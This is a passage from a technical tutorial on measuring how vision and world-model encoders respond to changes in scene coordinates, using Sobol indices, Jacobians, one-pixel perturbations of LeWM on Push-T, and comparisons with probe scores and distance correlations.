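Sobol indices instead divide up the variance of the output. A coordinate's main index is the share of variance it explains alone, and its total index adds every interaction involving it. For a·o, the expected output is zero whatever the value of a, and the same holds for o. Both main indices are therefore 0, and both total indices are 1 because all of the variance comes from the interaction.

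Kucherenko and Iooss give a formula for the total index of a single output. Summing it over the entries of a latent vector gives

total index of j = E‖φ(s) − φ(s⁽ʲ⁾)‖² / E‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is scene s with coordinate j redrawn at random from its range of values, and s′ is an unrelated scene. This is closely related to the relative shift defined above, with squared distances and changes of random size. For the encoder (a, 3o, 0.5t), the total indices are 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. They add up to 1 because its coordinates don't interact, whereas those of a·o add up to 2.

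The formula requires N(d + 1) encodings for N base scenes, or 7,000 for 1,000 scenes and six coordinates. Estimating the main indices as well takes N(d + 2) in the standard design. This is about a hundred times as many encodings as a Morris screening uses, but the computation is still modest for a small encoder unless each scene is slow to render.

A more serious limitation is that the Sobol decomposition assumes independent coordinates. If the gripper holds the block in most recordings, redrawing the block's position separately creates scenes outside the data distribution. The experimenter can instead compute a single index for the gripper and block as a group, but that index can't separate their contributions.

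The Jacobian can rule out coordinates with less computation. If the coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the total index of coordinate j is at most E[‖Jⱼ‖²] / (π²V), where V is the output's variance summed over all entries. A small average squared slope therefore guarantees a small total index, but a large one doesn't imply a large index. For example, the wave 0.01·sin(1000·o) has a large average squared slope but a small amplitude. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that ranking coordinates by slope and by total index can give very different results for highly non-linear functions.

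### Jacobians in practice

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), Cetin, Ball and colleagues used the Jacobian to find out why some agents fail to learn from camera images. They trained agents on 15,000 recorded steps of a simulated running robot. Agents trained on images randomly shifted by a few pixels scored 86.5 on average, compared with 9.2 for agents trained without the shifts.

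For 128 inputs, each a stack of frames, the researchers computed the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian with respect to the pixels, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Averaged over four seeds, this norm was 2.85 times as large for encoders trained without image shifts as for those trained with them. The researchers concluded that the encoders trained without shifts had picked up fine image detail that was useless for the task. However, the formula in their appendix leaves out the square root. If the calculation did too, the ratio of the norms would be about 1.7. Directly limiting the sensitivity of one encoder layer helped less than shifting the images, and the researchers regard low sensitivity as a by-product of good features.

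A norm over all pixels can't show which part of the scene an encoder responds to. Grouping the columns helps. In *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*, Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025) compressed measurements of simulated quantum systems and divided the encoder's Jacobian into three blocks, one for each kind of measurement. They compared each block's share:

r_f = ‖J_f‖_F / Σ_f′ ‖J_f′‖_F

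The density of particles and the interaction at each site had the largest norms, and the correlation between neighbouring sites had the smallest, for every system size and across three trained models. Rotating the latent space doesn't change these norms. In one model, the Jacobian's entries varied by only about 16% over 10,000 inputs, so a single average was a fair description. The Jacobian of a robot's encoder that responds to contact would probably vary much more. Coordinates can be grouped in the same way, for example by combining all the joint angles into one block.

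Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, ask a different question: how evenly an encoder's sensitivity is spread over directions. They use the singular values σᵢ of the Jacobian, which give the shift per unit of change along a set of perpendicular input directions, to define an effective rank:

effective rank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

For the encoder (a, 3o, 0.5t), the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5, so the effective rank is 4.5² / 10.25, or about 2.0 out of a possible 3. Doubling every output doesn't change the effective rank.

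Across 26 vision encoders, effective rank correlated at r = 0.69 with accuracy at matching pictures by which shape was in which position when the colours differed. Three common statistics of how the encoders' vectors are distributed had correlations with accuracy of 0.11 or less. Barlow Twins, an encoder trained to make its output entries uncorrelated, had an effective rank of 28.8 and an accuracy of 44.6%. One version of CLIP had an effective rank of 20.8 and an accuracy of 13.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

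The three most accurate encoders are also the only three that use the ResNet-50 network design, so the design may explain part of the correlation. This is less of a concern in a second test, which compared 13 versions of CLIP with broadly similar designs. Effective rank again correlated at 0.69 with accuracy on natural images and captions. The evidence supports a link between evenly spread sensitivity and representing how a scene is arranged. But effective rank doesn't identify individual coordinates, and an encoder could score high by responding evenly to things irrelevant to the task.

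### Comparing visual encoders under irrelevant changes

The relative shift is the natural measure for coordinates that should have no effect. *The Right Future for Action*, published in September 2026, uses it to indirectly compare three pretrained encoders: V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting video; DINOv2, which learned from still images; and VGGT, which learned to recover three-dimensional geometry. The researchers trained a separate robot policy with each encoder as a "teacher" and required the policy's compact internal state to predict the teacher's features for future frames. They then measured the shift in that state, not in the teacher's output.

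The seven changes were a different table texture, different lighting, and five kinds of image corruption, including Gaussian blur. Each shift is a cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two states, and is reported relative to the average cosine distance between different scenes. The policy taught by V-JEPA 2 shifted least under all seven changes, and its advantage was clearest for texture and blur.

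The order matches the policies' success on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with altered conditions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Teacher | Ordinary LIBERO | Changed lighting | Changed background | All LIBERO-Plus changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 87.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.2 | 88.2 | 44.3 | 52.8 |
| VGGT | 88.8 | 51.7 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| None | 91.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 24.0 |

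The comparison between the policies taught by V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2 is the most informative, because they perform almost equally well under ordinary conditions but differ by 47 points when the background changes. The policy taught by VGGT was weaker to begin with, so its poor results may have other causes. The researchers present the link between stable states and success as an association, and the teachers differ in too many ways for this experiment to show that one causes the other.

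The reference scenes used for the denominator should differ only in task-relevant coordinates, such as object position. If they also differ in texture, an encoder that responds strongly to texture will place them further apart, and its relative shift will look smaller than it should.

### What to report

A reader can't interpret a sensitivity without knowing which states the experimenter sampled. The experimenter should report the number of scenes, the recordings they came from and the number of separate episodes they cover, since neighbouring frames of one episode show nearly the same scene. The experimenter should also report the size and direction of each change, the units, the scaling and whether distances are squared.

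A report should give the spread over scenes with every average. Sakib and colleagues, for example, give the median and interquartile range of their placements. A report that compares two coordinates by a ratio can use either the average of the per-scene ratios or the ratio of the average shifts, but it should say which, because the two can disagree. Suppose the object's shift is 2 in each of two scenes, while the robot's is 1 in one and 4 in the other. The average of the object-to-robot ratios is 1.25, which makes the object's shift look larger, but the ratio of the average shifts is 0.8, which makes the robot's look larger.

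Different random seeds can change either the images used for measurement or the training of the encoder. Chung and Kim repeated their measurement with five random sets of images, and the results for each encoder varied by about 2% or less, so the measurement is precise for a given trained encoder. Testing whether retraining the encoder would give the same sensitivity requires several training runs. Cetin and colleagues used four, and Frohnert and colleagues used three.

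The experimenter should also run the same test on an encoder with the same design but random weights. Chung and Kim found that untrained networks had an average effective rank of about 31 and exceeded their trained versions in every case, so a high effective rank alone does not show that an encoder has learned anything. Raw pixels serve as a similar baseline. In the Meta-World tasks, Sakib and colleagues found exchange rates of 6.3 to 35 for raw pixels, well above those for most of the learned encoders. The arm dominates the latent distance largely because it takes up so much of the image, and training appears to have reduced that imbalance without removing it.

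## A worked measurement: block and agent positions in a world model

LeWM's planner chooses actions only by their squared latent distance from a goal image, but no part of its training specifies which objects that distance should depend on. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar and colleagues measured this dependence for one trained model on Push-T. They redrew each of 4,000 scenes with one change at a time, to the agent's position, the block's position or the block's angle, and recorded how far the representation moved, reporting the results in enough detail to check the figures against one another.

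### The model and the task

In Push-T, a round agent moves around a square arena, 224 pixels wide in the camera image, and pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position and angle. The evaluation counts a position as correct if it is within 8.8 pixels of its target, and the block's angle as correct if it is within 20° of its target. Maes and colleagues trained LeWM on 20,000 recorded expert episodes of this task, which average 196 steps each.

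The encoder is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and learns how they relate to one another. It turns a single image into 192 numbers, so an experimenter can move an object without having to keep earlier frames consistent. A second network, the predictor, takes recent vectors and an action and predicts the next vector. Training minimises

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z)

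where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted vector, zₜ₊₁ is the vector that the encoder gives for the next image, Z is a batch of vectors, and λ is a weight (0.09 in the model tested).

SIGReg, the regulariser that spreads the vectors out, projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions, giving one number per vector in each direction. For each direction, it penalises the distribution of these numbers for differing from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, vectors whose projections match this Gaussian in every direction follow an isotropic 192-dimensional Gaussian, which has the same variance in all directions.

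Bhosikar and colleagues tested the publicly released checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights, and took two precautions worth copying. First, they confirmed that it reached the published planning success of 96% on the original episodes, though it reached 85% to 87% on other sets of episodes. Second, they ran the encoder in evaluation mode. In training mode, the batch normalisation in the encoder's final step would rescale each vector using the other images in the batch, so a scene's representation would depend on which other scenes were encoded with it.

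### Moving each object by one pixel

Moving the block by one pixel shifts the representation by 0.82 on average, and moving the agent by one pixel shifts it by 0.28. These shifts are 4.2% and 1.4% of the median distance between unrelated scenes, which is 19.7. The encoder is about 2.9 times as sensitive to the block's position as to the agent's.

Both positions are in pixels and have the same tolerance, so scaling by unit or by tolerance gives the same ranking. Bhosikar and colleagues put the ratio at roughly three to four at the success tolerances. Scaling by standard deviation could give a different answer, but the paper doesn't report how widely each position varies in the recordings.

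A one-pixel error in the block's position adds 0.67 to the planner's squared distance, while the same error in the agent's position adds 0.08. A planner close to its goal would therefore correct a 1-pixel error in the block's position even if doing so introduced an error of almost 3 pixels in the agent's. Experiments with displaced goal images can test whether the planner really behaves this way.

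For Push-T, the agent's shift is smaller than the zero-change control, so the researchers seem to have compared two redrawn images instead of a redrawn image with a recorded one.

The block also covers more of the image than the agent does, so moving it changes more pixels. The paper doesn't report results for raw pixels or an untrained encoder, so it is unclear how much of the factor of 2.9 comes from training.

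### Larger moves and the ceiling

Moving the block 16 pixels shifts the representation by 59% of the distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels produces a shift of 88%. If the response stayed proportional to the block's displacement, these shifts would be 67% (a distance of 13.1) and 133% (26.2). The second 16 pixels add only 29 percentage points, so the response is approaching saturation.

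The height of the ceiling follows from the training target. If z and z′ are independent draws from the Gaussian that SIGReg aims at, the difference between them has variance 2 in each of the 192 entries, so

E‖z − z′‖² = 2 · 192 = 384, and √384 ≈ 19.6

This is almost exactly the measured 19.7. Bhosikar and colleagues don't make the comparison, but *Beyond a single latent space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reference value. It gives a mean distance of 19.57 with a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly all unrelated pairs should be about equally far apart. Once the block has moved far enough for the two vectors to be effectively independent, moving it further adds little distance between them.

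The match doesn't prove that LeWM's representations are isotropic, because the mean squared distance between independent draws from any distribution is twice the total variance, however unevenly that variance is spread. Bhosikar and colleagues count only about 101 active dimensions out of 192. The total variance is close to the target, but much of it lies in fewer directions. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in closely related models, where the effective number of dimensions, calculated from the entropy of the variances, ranged from 74 to 111.

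The target also limits how far the representation can move in a straight line. Nearly all vectors drawn from this Gaussian have a length close to √192, or 13.9, so they lie near the surface of a sphere with a diameter of 27.7. At 0.82 per pixel, a straight path would cross the whole sphere after 34 pixels. The block can move much further than that, so the representation has to change direction to keep responding at this rate.

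The 59% figure at 16 pixels varies with the scenes or the way the block moves. In the 50 goal images used for the zero-change control, moving the block 17.5 pixels typically shifted the representation by 16.7, or 85% of the distance between unrelated scenes. The extra 1.5 pixels can't account for the difference, and the paper doesn't explain it. The two measurements used different sets of scenes and may have moved the block in different directions, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact height at 16 pixels.

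Saturation also occurs on other tasks. In Two-Room, where an agent has to pass through a door to reach a target, moving the agent 32 pixels gave a median squared distance of 390, slightly above the 384 expected for independent draws. Zhao and colleagues also found that LeWM's distances approach this reference after a short physical distance in both Two-Room and Reacher.

A planner therefore gets a clear signal from the block's position near the goal and a weak one far from it. This may be one reason LeWM does worse on distant goals. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Push-T, it succeeded 56% of the time when the goal image came from 50 steps ahead and 20% of the time at 100 steps. Prediction errors also accumulate over longer plans, so these results don't isolate the effect of saturation. The ceiling is also central to a disagreement with Hu, Zheng and colleagues over how well latent distance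 ranks scenes by their true distance.

### Swapping objects between scenes

One-pixel moves measure the local response. To compare the objects over their full range, Bhosikar and colleagues took pairs of unrelated scenes, A and B, and transplanted one part of B into A. Their description corresponds to

share = E‖φ(A with B's part) − φ(A)‖² / E‖φ(B) − φ(A)‖²

The last column converts each share into a typical latent distance, taking 19.7 for a complete change of scene.

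| Transplanted part | Share of mean squared distance | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|
| Block position and angle | 99% | 19.6 |
| Block position only | 90% | 18.7 |
| Block angle only | 61% | 15.4 |
| Agent position | 44% | 13.1 |

The agent's position has a substantial effect on the representation, although the first row might suggest that it accounts for only 1% of the distance. In the last row, a scene with A's agent and B's block is compared with B, so the two scenes differ only in the agent's position. Their squared distance averages 44% of that between unrelated scenes, which is about two-thirds of the unsquared distance. Transplanting the block therefore moves the representation about as far as changing the whole scene, but to a different place.

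The share has the same form as the total Sobol index, so it includes interactions. If the encoder added a vector for the block to a vector for the agent, and the two objects varied independently, their shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 143%. Assuming independence, 43% of the variance comes from interaction, 56% from the block alone and 1% from the agent alone. Moving the agent shifts the representation a long way, but the direction depends strongly on where the block is.

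This breakdown is approximate because the agent has to be next to the block to push it, so their positions are related in expert recordings. Swapping can also place the agent on top of the block, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed such scenes.

The shares for block position and block angle add up to 151%, but changing both gives 99%. The ceiling explains most of this overlap, because changing the position uses most of the available distance and leaves little for the angle to add. For a standardised representation, Zhao and colleagues write the mean squared distance as 2·192·(1 − ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the two vectors. A share of 90% leaves a correlation of 0.10, and a share of 61% leaves 0.39. If the two changes act separately and their correlations multiply, about 0.04 remains, for a combined share of 96%.

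Saturation also narrows the gap between the block's and the agent's effects on the representation. A one-pixel move of the block shifts the representation 2.9 times as far as a one-pixel move of the agent. When each object takes its position from an unrelated scene, the ratio is √(0.90/0.44), or about 1.4. A claim that the block "dominates" latent distance should therefore specify the size of the position change.

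### The direction of the shift

Bhosikar and colleagues next tested whether the representation keeps shifting in the same direction when an object is moved farther. They estimated the initial direction from a very small move, then computed the cosine between that direction and the representation's shift under a larger move. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

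The cosine was 0.90 to 0.93 for block moves of 2 to 4 pixels and fell for larger moves, as the table shows. The last column gives the squared cosine, which is roughly the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the starting direction.

| Block move | Cosine with starting direction | Share along starting direction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.82 | 67% |
| 16 pixels | 0.65 | 42% |
| 32 pixels | 0.28 | 8% |

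Rotating the block had a similar effect, with the cosine falling from 0.93 at 5° to 0.30 at 45°. Moving the agent by up to 16 pixels left the cosine near 0.88.

This curvature explains much of the saturation. If the representation moves at a steady 0.82 per pixel along a circular arc of length L, and the overall shift makes an angle θ, in radians, with the starting direction, then the size of that shift is L·sin θ/θ. At 16 pixels, a cosine of 0.65 gives θ = 0.86 and a predicted shift of 59%, which matches the measurement. At 32 pixels, the predicted shift is 99% and the measured shift is 88%, so bending accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall from the 133% that a straight path would give. The true path isn't a circle, and the published figures combine many scenes, but the calculation suggests that the encoder keeps responding to each further pixel of block movement at a similar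 rate, even when the distance from the original scene has nearly stopped growing.

The researchers conclude that the block's path is strongly curved and the agent's is nearly straight, but the agent's path is also much shorter. At 0.28 latent units per pixel, a 16-pixel agent move covers about 4.5 units, the same as a block move of about 5.5 pixels. Interpolating between the published values gives the block a cosine of about 0.87 at that distance, close to the agent's 0.88. A fair comparison of curvature would need agent moves of 40 pixels or more.

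The starting direction also differs from scene to scene. Capturing 90% of the response to block position took 52 of the roughly 101 active dimensions. Two would have been enough for every scene if moving the block sideways always shifted the representation in one direction and moving it up always shifted it in another. Reaching the same 90% took 39 dimensions for the block's angle and 55 for the agent's position.

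The 52 block dimensions also captured 60% of the response to the agent and 57% of general variation between scenes. A random 52 of 101 equally active dimensions would capture 51% on average, so the block's dimensions are only slightly specialised.

Within a single scene, the two objects are easier to separate. The median absolute cosine between the shift in the representation from moving the block and the shift from moving the agent was 0.12 to 0.21 (angles of about 78° to 83°). If the encoder recorded only the block's position relative to the agent, the absolute cosine would be 1, so this result rules out such an encoder.

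Someone who wants to edit a representation so that the block appears further to the right can find a single "block direction" that works in a given scene for shifts of a few pixels. But for a 32-pixel shift, hardly any of the required change lies along that direction, and another scene needs a different one. Bhosikar and colleagues also tried fixed linear edits to the encoder. Either the predictor undid the edit after brief retraining, or the edit caused an obvious jump in prediction error. A nonlinear probe could still recover the block's pose even after an optimal method had removed linearly readable information.

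A fixed direction may still be enough to read the position. Suppose an encoder outputs (o, cos 10o, sin 10o) for an object at position o. As the object moves, the direction of the shift in the output keeps changing, but the first number always equals the position. A fixed edit requires the whole shift to stay consistent, while reading the position requires this of only one component.

### Other checkpoints, regularisers and tasks

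With 4,000 scenes, the averages should be precise for this checkpoint, but another training run might give different ones. Maes and colleagues trained LeWM on Push-T with three random seeds and averaged 96.0% planning success, with a variation of 2.8 points. Similar success rates don't show that the three encoders weight the block and agent similarly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWM on Two-Room, reports that in one checkpoint, positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as positions in the same room at equal physical distance. This measurement might have explained a behavioural effect, but the effect disappeared with another checkpoint, so the paper presents the ratio as a property of the first checkpoint's encoder only.

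Measuring a single model also can't show why the block has more weight. LeWM's training includes no reward or goal, so it can't have learned directly that the task is about the block. The Gaussian target may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues prove that if a linear encoder gives its outputs equal variance in every direction, squared latent distance weights each direction in the original state by the inverse of its variance. For example, if the agent's position has twice the standard deviation of the block's and the two are independent, moving the block one pixel shifts the representation twice as far as moving the agent one pixel.

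This rule may explain part of the difference on Push-T. The median separation between block positions in random pairs of scenes is 51 pixels. If the agent's positions were spread evenly over the whole arena, their median separation would be about 115 pixels, and inverse variance would give a ratio of about 2.2, below the measured 2.9. The rule is also a weak constraint on a neural network. Kang and colleagues give the example of rotating each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, which leaves the distribution the same but changes the distances between neighbouring points.

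Another regulariser can produce a very different result on the same task. In *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Push-T models with a term that only requires the vectors to vary by at least a minimum amount along random directions. Averaged over six training seeds, linear readouts recovered the agent's position but could lose the block when it was at rest. The researchers' explanation is that the block is usually still and moves only on contact, so actions account for little of its variation. An encoder can reduce its prediction error by shrinking the part of the vector that represents the block, and may lose the block altogether if it must share limited space with the agent's position. The readouts recovered the block again after the researchers added a term that penalises fast change in some entries and a predictor that copies the current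 vector by default.

Ren and colleagues measured decodability, so their results aren't directly comparable with a latent shift of 0.82 or 0.28. Repeating the one-pixel test on their encoders would show whether the order of the two sensitivities reverses.

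## Checking the result against decoding probes and distance correlations

Moving the Push-T block by one pixel shifts LeWM's representation almost three times as far as moving the agent by one pixel. Three months before that measurement, however, Hu and colleagues studied the same kind of model on the same task and concluded that physical state can barely influence latent distance. They used decoding probes and a rank correlation that measures whether scenes that differ more physically are also further apart in latent space. Both tests take less work than perturbation because they don't require redrawing a scene, but their results can differ from perturbation results.

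### What a probe score means

A linear probe predicts a coordinate as a weighted sum of the latent vector's entries. The experimenter fits the weights on some scenes and scores the predictions on others:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the coordinate)

A score of 1 means exact recovery, 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse.

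For LeWM on Push-T, Hu and colleagues report linear-probe R² scores of 0.92 for each of the agent's coordinates, 0.97 and 0.96 for the block's, and 0.90 and 0.87 for the cosine and sine of the block's angle. The agent and block score almost equally well despite the gap in sensitivity, because a probe can compensate for a weak response with larger weights. An R² of 0.92 is high but still leaves a typical error of about 28% of the coordinate's standard deviation, since √0.08 is about 0.28.

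A decoding score depends on the probe as well as the encoder. A small neural network can recover information that a linear probe cannot, but in this study the networks generally scored lower, probably because they were trained only briefly. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar and colleagues trained a network probe on about 20,000 redrawn Push-T scenes, and its median errors were only 1.2 pixels for the block and 2.3 for the agent. So a poor score from a single probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

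### Correlating latent distance with physical distance

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. The experimenter takes many pairs of scenes, ranks them by physical distance and again by latent distance, and correlates the ranks. If three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 cm apart physically and 4, 9 and 10 apart in latent space, the correlation is 1, because the order is the same. Swapping the last two latent distances lowers it to 0.5. Squaring either set of distances doesn't change the correlation, because it preserves their order.

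Hu and colleagues used 1.12 million pairs per task. They rescaled every state coordinate to the same standard deviation before computing physical distances, so on Push-T, two of the six equally weighted coordinates describe the agent's position and four describe the block's position and angle. They compared LeWM with DINO-WM, a world model that plans with frozen DINOv2 features. DINO-WM has the higher correlation on all five tasks except PointMaze, where a ball moves through a maze.

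| Model | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | .00 | .13 | .18 | .41 | .52 |
| DINO-WM | .46 | .70 | .46 | .85 | .50 |

Each figure covers the whole state at once, so a low value does not show which coordinate is responsible, and a high value is possible even if some coordinates do not contribute.

### Metric leverage and exact recovery

To explain how a probe can succeed where distances fail, Hu and colleagues divide latent distance among directions. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in latent space, starting with the one along which the vectors vary most. Let cⱼ be a vector's position along direction j, and λⱼ the variance of cⱼ over all scenes. The squared distance between two scenes is the sum of (cⱼ − c′ⱼ)² over all directions. For two independently drawn scenes, each term has the average

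metric leverage of direction j = E[(cⱼ − c′ⱼ)²] = 2λⱼ

because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw.

They then prove that exact recovery guarantees almost nothing about distance. For any number of state coordinates and any larger number of latent dimensions, some encoder lets a linear probe recover the state perfectly while the correlation between squared latent distance and squared state distance is as close to zero as one likes. (The proof uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks.)

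For example, a latent representation can have 12 dimensions, ten of which are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, unrelated to the state. The other two are the state coordinates, which have variance 1 before being multiplied by α = 0.5. A probe recovers the state exactly by doubling those two entries, but each of the two has a metric leverage of 0.5, compared with 2 for each noise entry.

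Let A be the squared distance that the ten unrelated entries contribute, and B the squared state distance. The squared latent distance is A + 0.25·B. Each squared difference between two draws of a variance-1 Gaussian has a variance of 8, so Var(A) = 80 and Var(B) = 16. Since A and B are independent,

- the covariance of A + 0.25·B with B is 0.25 · 16 = 4;
- the variance of A + 0.25·B is 80 + 0.0625 · 16 = 81;
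- the correlation is 4 / (√81 · √16) = 4/36 = 1/9.

Lowering α to 0.25 leaves recovery exact and cuts the correlation to about 0.03.

A perturbation test on this encoder would be consistent with the correlation. Moving one state coordinate by a standard deviation shifts the vector by 0.5, while unrelated scenes are typically √21, or about 4.6, apart. Replacing both state coordinates with those of another scene produces only 1/21, or about 5%, of the mean squared distance between unrelated scenes.

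The correlation can be low even when the encoder does not shrink the state. With α = 1, every direction has the same leverage, as in LeWM's Gaussian target, and the correlation is only √(2/12), or 0.41. With six state coordinates among 192 equal directions, the same formula gives 0.18, close to the 0.13 for LeWM on Push-T. This could explain the LeWM result only if the other 186 directions vary independently of the state, which the perturbation results can test.

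### Training for distance and training for decodability

If distance matters to a planner and decodability alone does not, training an encoder to improve its distances should help more than training it to make the state decodable. Hu and colleagues' method, SCALE (State-Calibrated Latent Embeddings), adds a term to LeWM's training loss that directly increases the correlation between latent and state distances. At each training step, it draws 4,096 pairs of frames, half with both frames from the same short clip and half with frames from different episodes. It then minimises 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the pairs' squared latent distances and squared state distances. Training needs the simulator's true states, but planning still uses only images.

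The control, called Aux, receives the same state information through a small extra network that has to predict the state from the latent vector. This makes the state easier to decode without requiring it to affect distance. On Push-T, Aux raised the average linear probe score from 0.92 to 0.98 but raised the rank correlation only from 0.13 to 0.18.

The next table gives planning success in per cent, averaged over five search budgets. The planner refines 300 candidate plans 30 times at the largest budget and 10 plans three times at the smallest. Each method had two training runs, with 600 test episodes per run at each budget.

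| Task | LeWM | SCALE | Aux | DINO-WM | Correlation, SCALE | Correlation, Aux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 51.7 | .77 | .18 |
| Reacher | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | .53 | .17 |
| Cube | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 62.5 | .56 | .03 |
| Two-Room | 82.5 | 92.7 | 83.3 | 98.2 | .77 | .41 |
| PointMaze | 80.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 90.4 | .80 | .52 |

Two-Room gives the clearest support for the argument. SCALE raised both the correlation and success considerably, while Aux left the correlation unchanged and raised success by less than a point. Push-T does not fit the argument, because SCALE increased the correlation almost sixfold, yet Aux did at least as well with hardly any increase. Hu and colleagues suggest that recovering the block's pose precisely may matter more on this task.

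Giving the correlation more weight in training does not always raise success. In a single training run on PointMaze, success was 80.2% without the SCALE term, 91.7% at a weight of 0.03, 83.4% at the standard weight of 0.1 and 75.2% at a weight of 1. On Two-Room, success rose with each increase in weight, to 95.5%.

DINO-WM is also an exception to the link between correlation and success on Push-T. Its correlation is .70, but its success rate is the lowest of the four, at 51.7%. One possible reason is its prediction error, which was eight times LeWM's relative to the spread of outcomes in each model's own latent space. But DINO-WM's rankings of candidate plans from predicted and actual outcomes agreed almost as well as LeWM's, with a Kendall rank correlation of .70 against .73. Poor encoding of the block's angle may be another reason. Success on the task depends on the angle, and a linear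 probe recovered its sine with an R² of only 0.59 from DINO-WM, compared with 0.87 from LeWM. A correlation over six coordinates can stay high while the encoder represents one of them poorly. The study does not test this explanation.

A theorem in the same paper relates correlation to the quality of the planner's choice, but its bound is informative only when the correlation is close to 1. If predictions are exact and the planner picks the best-scoring of M candidates, the squared state distance of its choice exceeds the best available by at most 2·s·√(M(1 − r)). Here s is the standard deviation of squared state distances among the candidates, and r is the Pearson correlation between latent and state distances to the goal. With 300 candidates and r = 0.77, the bound is 16.6 standard deviations. It falls below one standard deviation only when the correlation is above 0.999.

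Wang and colleagues changed LeWM's training in a different way and also found that probe accuracy did not track planning success. After one training epoch on Push-T, their four working variants differed by at most 0.03 in probe R², while success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. They then measured rank agreement between the latent cost of random plans and the plans' real outcomes. Agreement rose from .28 for LeWM to .42 with an added inverse-dynamics loss, and success rose to 64.0%. Adding a loss for predicting actions towards a goal left agreement at .41 but raised success to 92.7%. So rank agreement did not account for most of the improvement, though each variant was trained only once.

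### Does state barely influence distance?

Bhosikar and colleagues accept the low correlation on Push-T but dispute what it means. They obtained a correlation of .16 over 6.3 million pairs, close to the published .13, and then split the pairs by physical separation.

| Pairs | Median block separation | Median latent distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 8.0 | .57 |
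| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 18.5 | .41 |
| Remaining 95% | 53 pixels | 19.7 | .11 |

They attribute the low overall correlation to saturation, because most random pairs are far enough apart to be in the saturated range. Among pairs with similar block angles, the correlation was .47 for block separations up to about 16 pixels and .02 for larger ones.

This is good evidence of a local relationship. Narrowing a variable's range usually weakens a correlation, so a rise among the closest pairs is stronger evidence than its size alone would indicate. The transplant test also rules out unrelated information filling most of the latent space. If the state occupied six of 192 equal and independent directions, transplanting all of it would account for about 3% of the mean squared distance, but transplanting the block's pose alone accounted for 99%. Little varies in Push-T images apart from the agent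 and the block, so the remaining directions must mostly encode the same state nonlinearly.

For Push-T, state strongly influences latent distance, so "barely influences" is wrong. But beyond a short range, the distance no longer orders scenes by how much their states differ. Hu and colleagues' measurement is still correct about that ordering, which planning toward a distant goal requires.

Distance is also informative over a narrower range than the reply suggests. The closest 0.1% of pairs have a median block separation of 4 pixels, less than half the task's tolerance of 8.8, so the .57 mostly describes differences too small to affect success. For the closest 5% of pairs, the median latent distance is already 94% of the ceiling.

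In Wang and colleagues' results for LeWM on Push-T, agreement between latent and real cost fell from .40 among the planner's initial random candidates to .23 halfway through the search and .04 among the final 30. This complicates Bhosikar and colleagues' argument that the planner refines its plans at short range. Part of the fall is a selection effect, because the planner keeps the candidates with the lowest latent costs, which leaves little variation in cost to correlate. Prediction errors and the single epoch of training could also have lowered the figures. The result shows that local sensitivity does not guarantee a good final choice, though the encoder may still be informative at short range.

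The split by distance covers only Push-T, so it doesn't explain the low correlations on Cube, Reacher and Two-Room. Bhosikar and colleagues did not study PointMaze. Cube matters most because its correlation is .00, even though the encoder responds to the cube's position. Moving the cube 8 cm typically shifts the representation by 14.9, about three-quarters of the distance that the Gaussian target implies for unrelated scenes. Saturation may not fully explain the correlation, though. Hu and colleagues' state for Cube includes two numbers for the gripper's rotation, for which LeWM's linear probe scored 0.76 and −0.26. Those numbers supply two-ninths of the average squared state distance, so information missing from the representation may also have lowered the correlation. Rotating only the gripper and measuring the latent shift would help settle this.

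### When distance levels off and then falls

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, August 2026) supplies part of the missing analysis for Two-Room. Singh tested a reproduction of LeWM by drawing the agent at recorded positions and comparing latent distances with true distances over 7,140 pairs.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
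| 0–20 | 15.9 | .67 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 | .18 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 | .10 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 | −.03 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 | falling |

The mean barely rises past about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120. The original authors' released weights show the same pattern, so the reproduction didn't cause it. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units.

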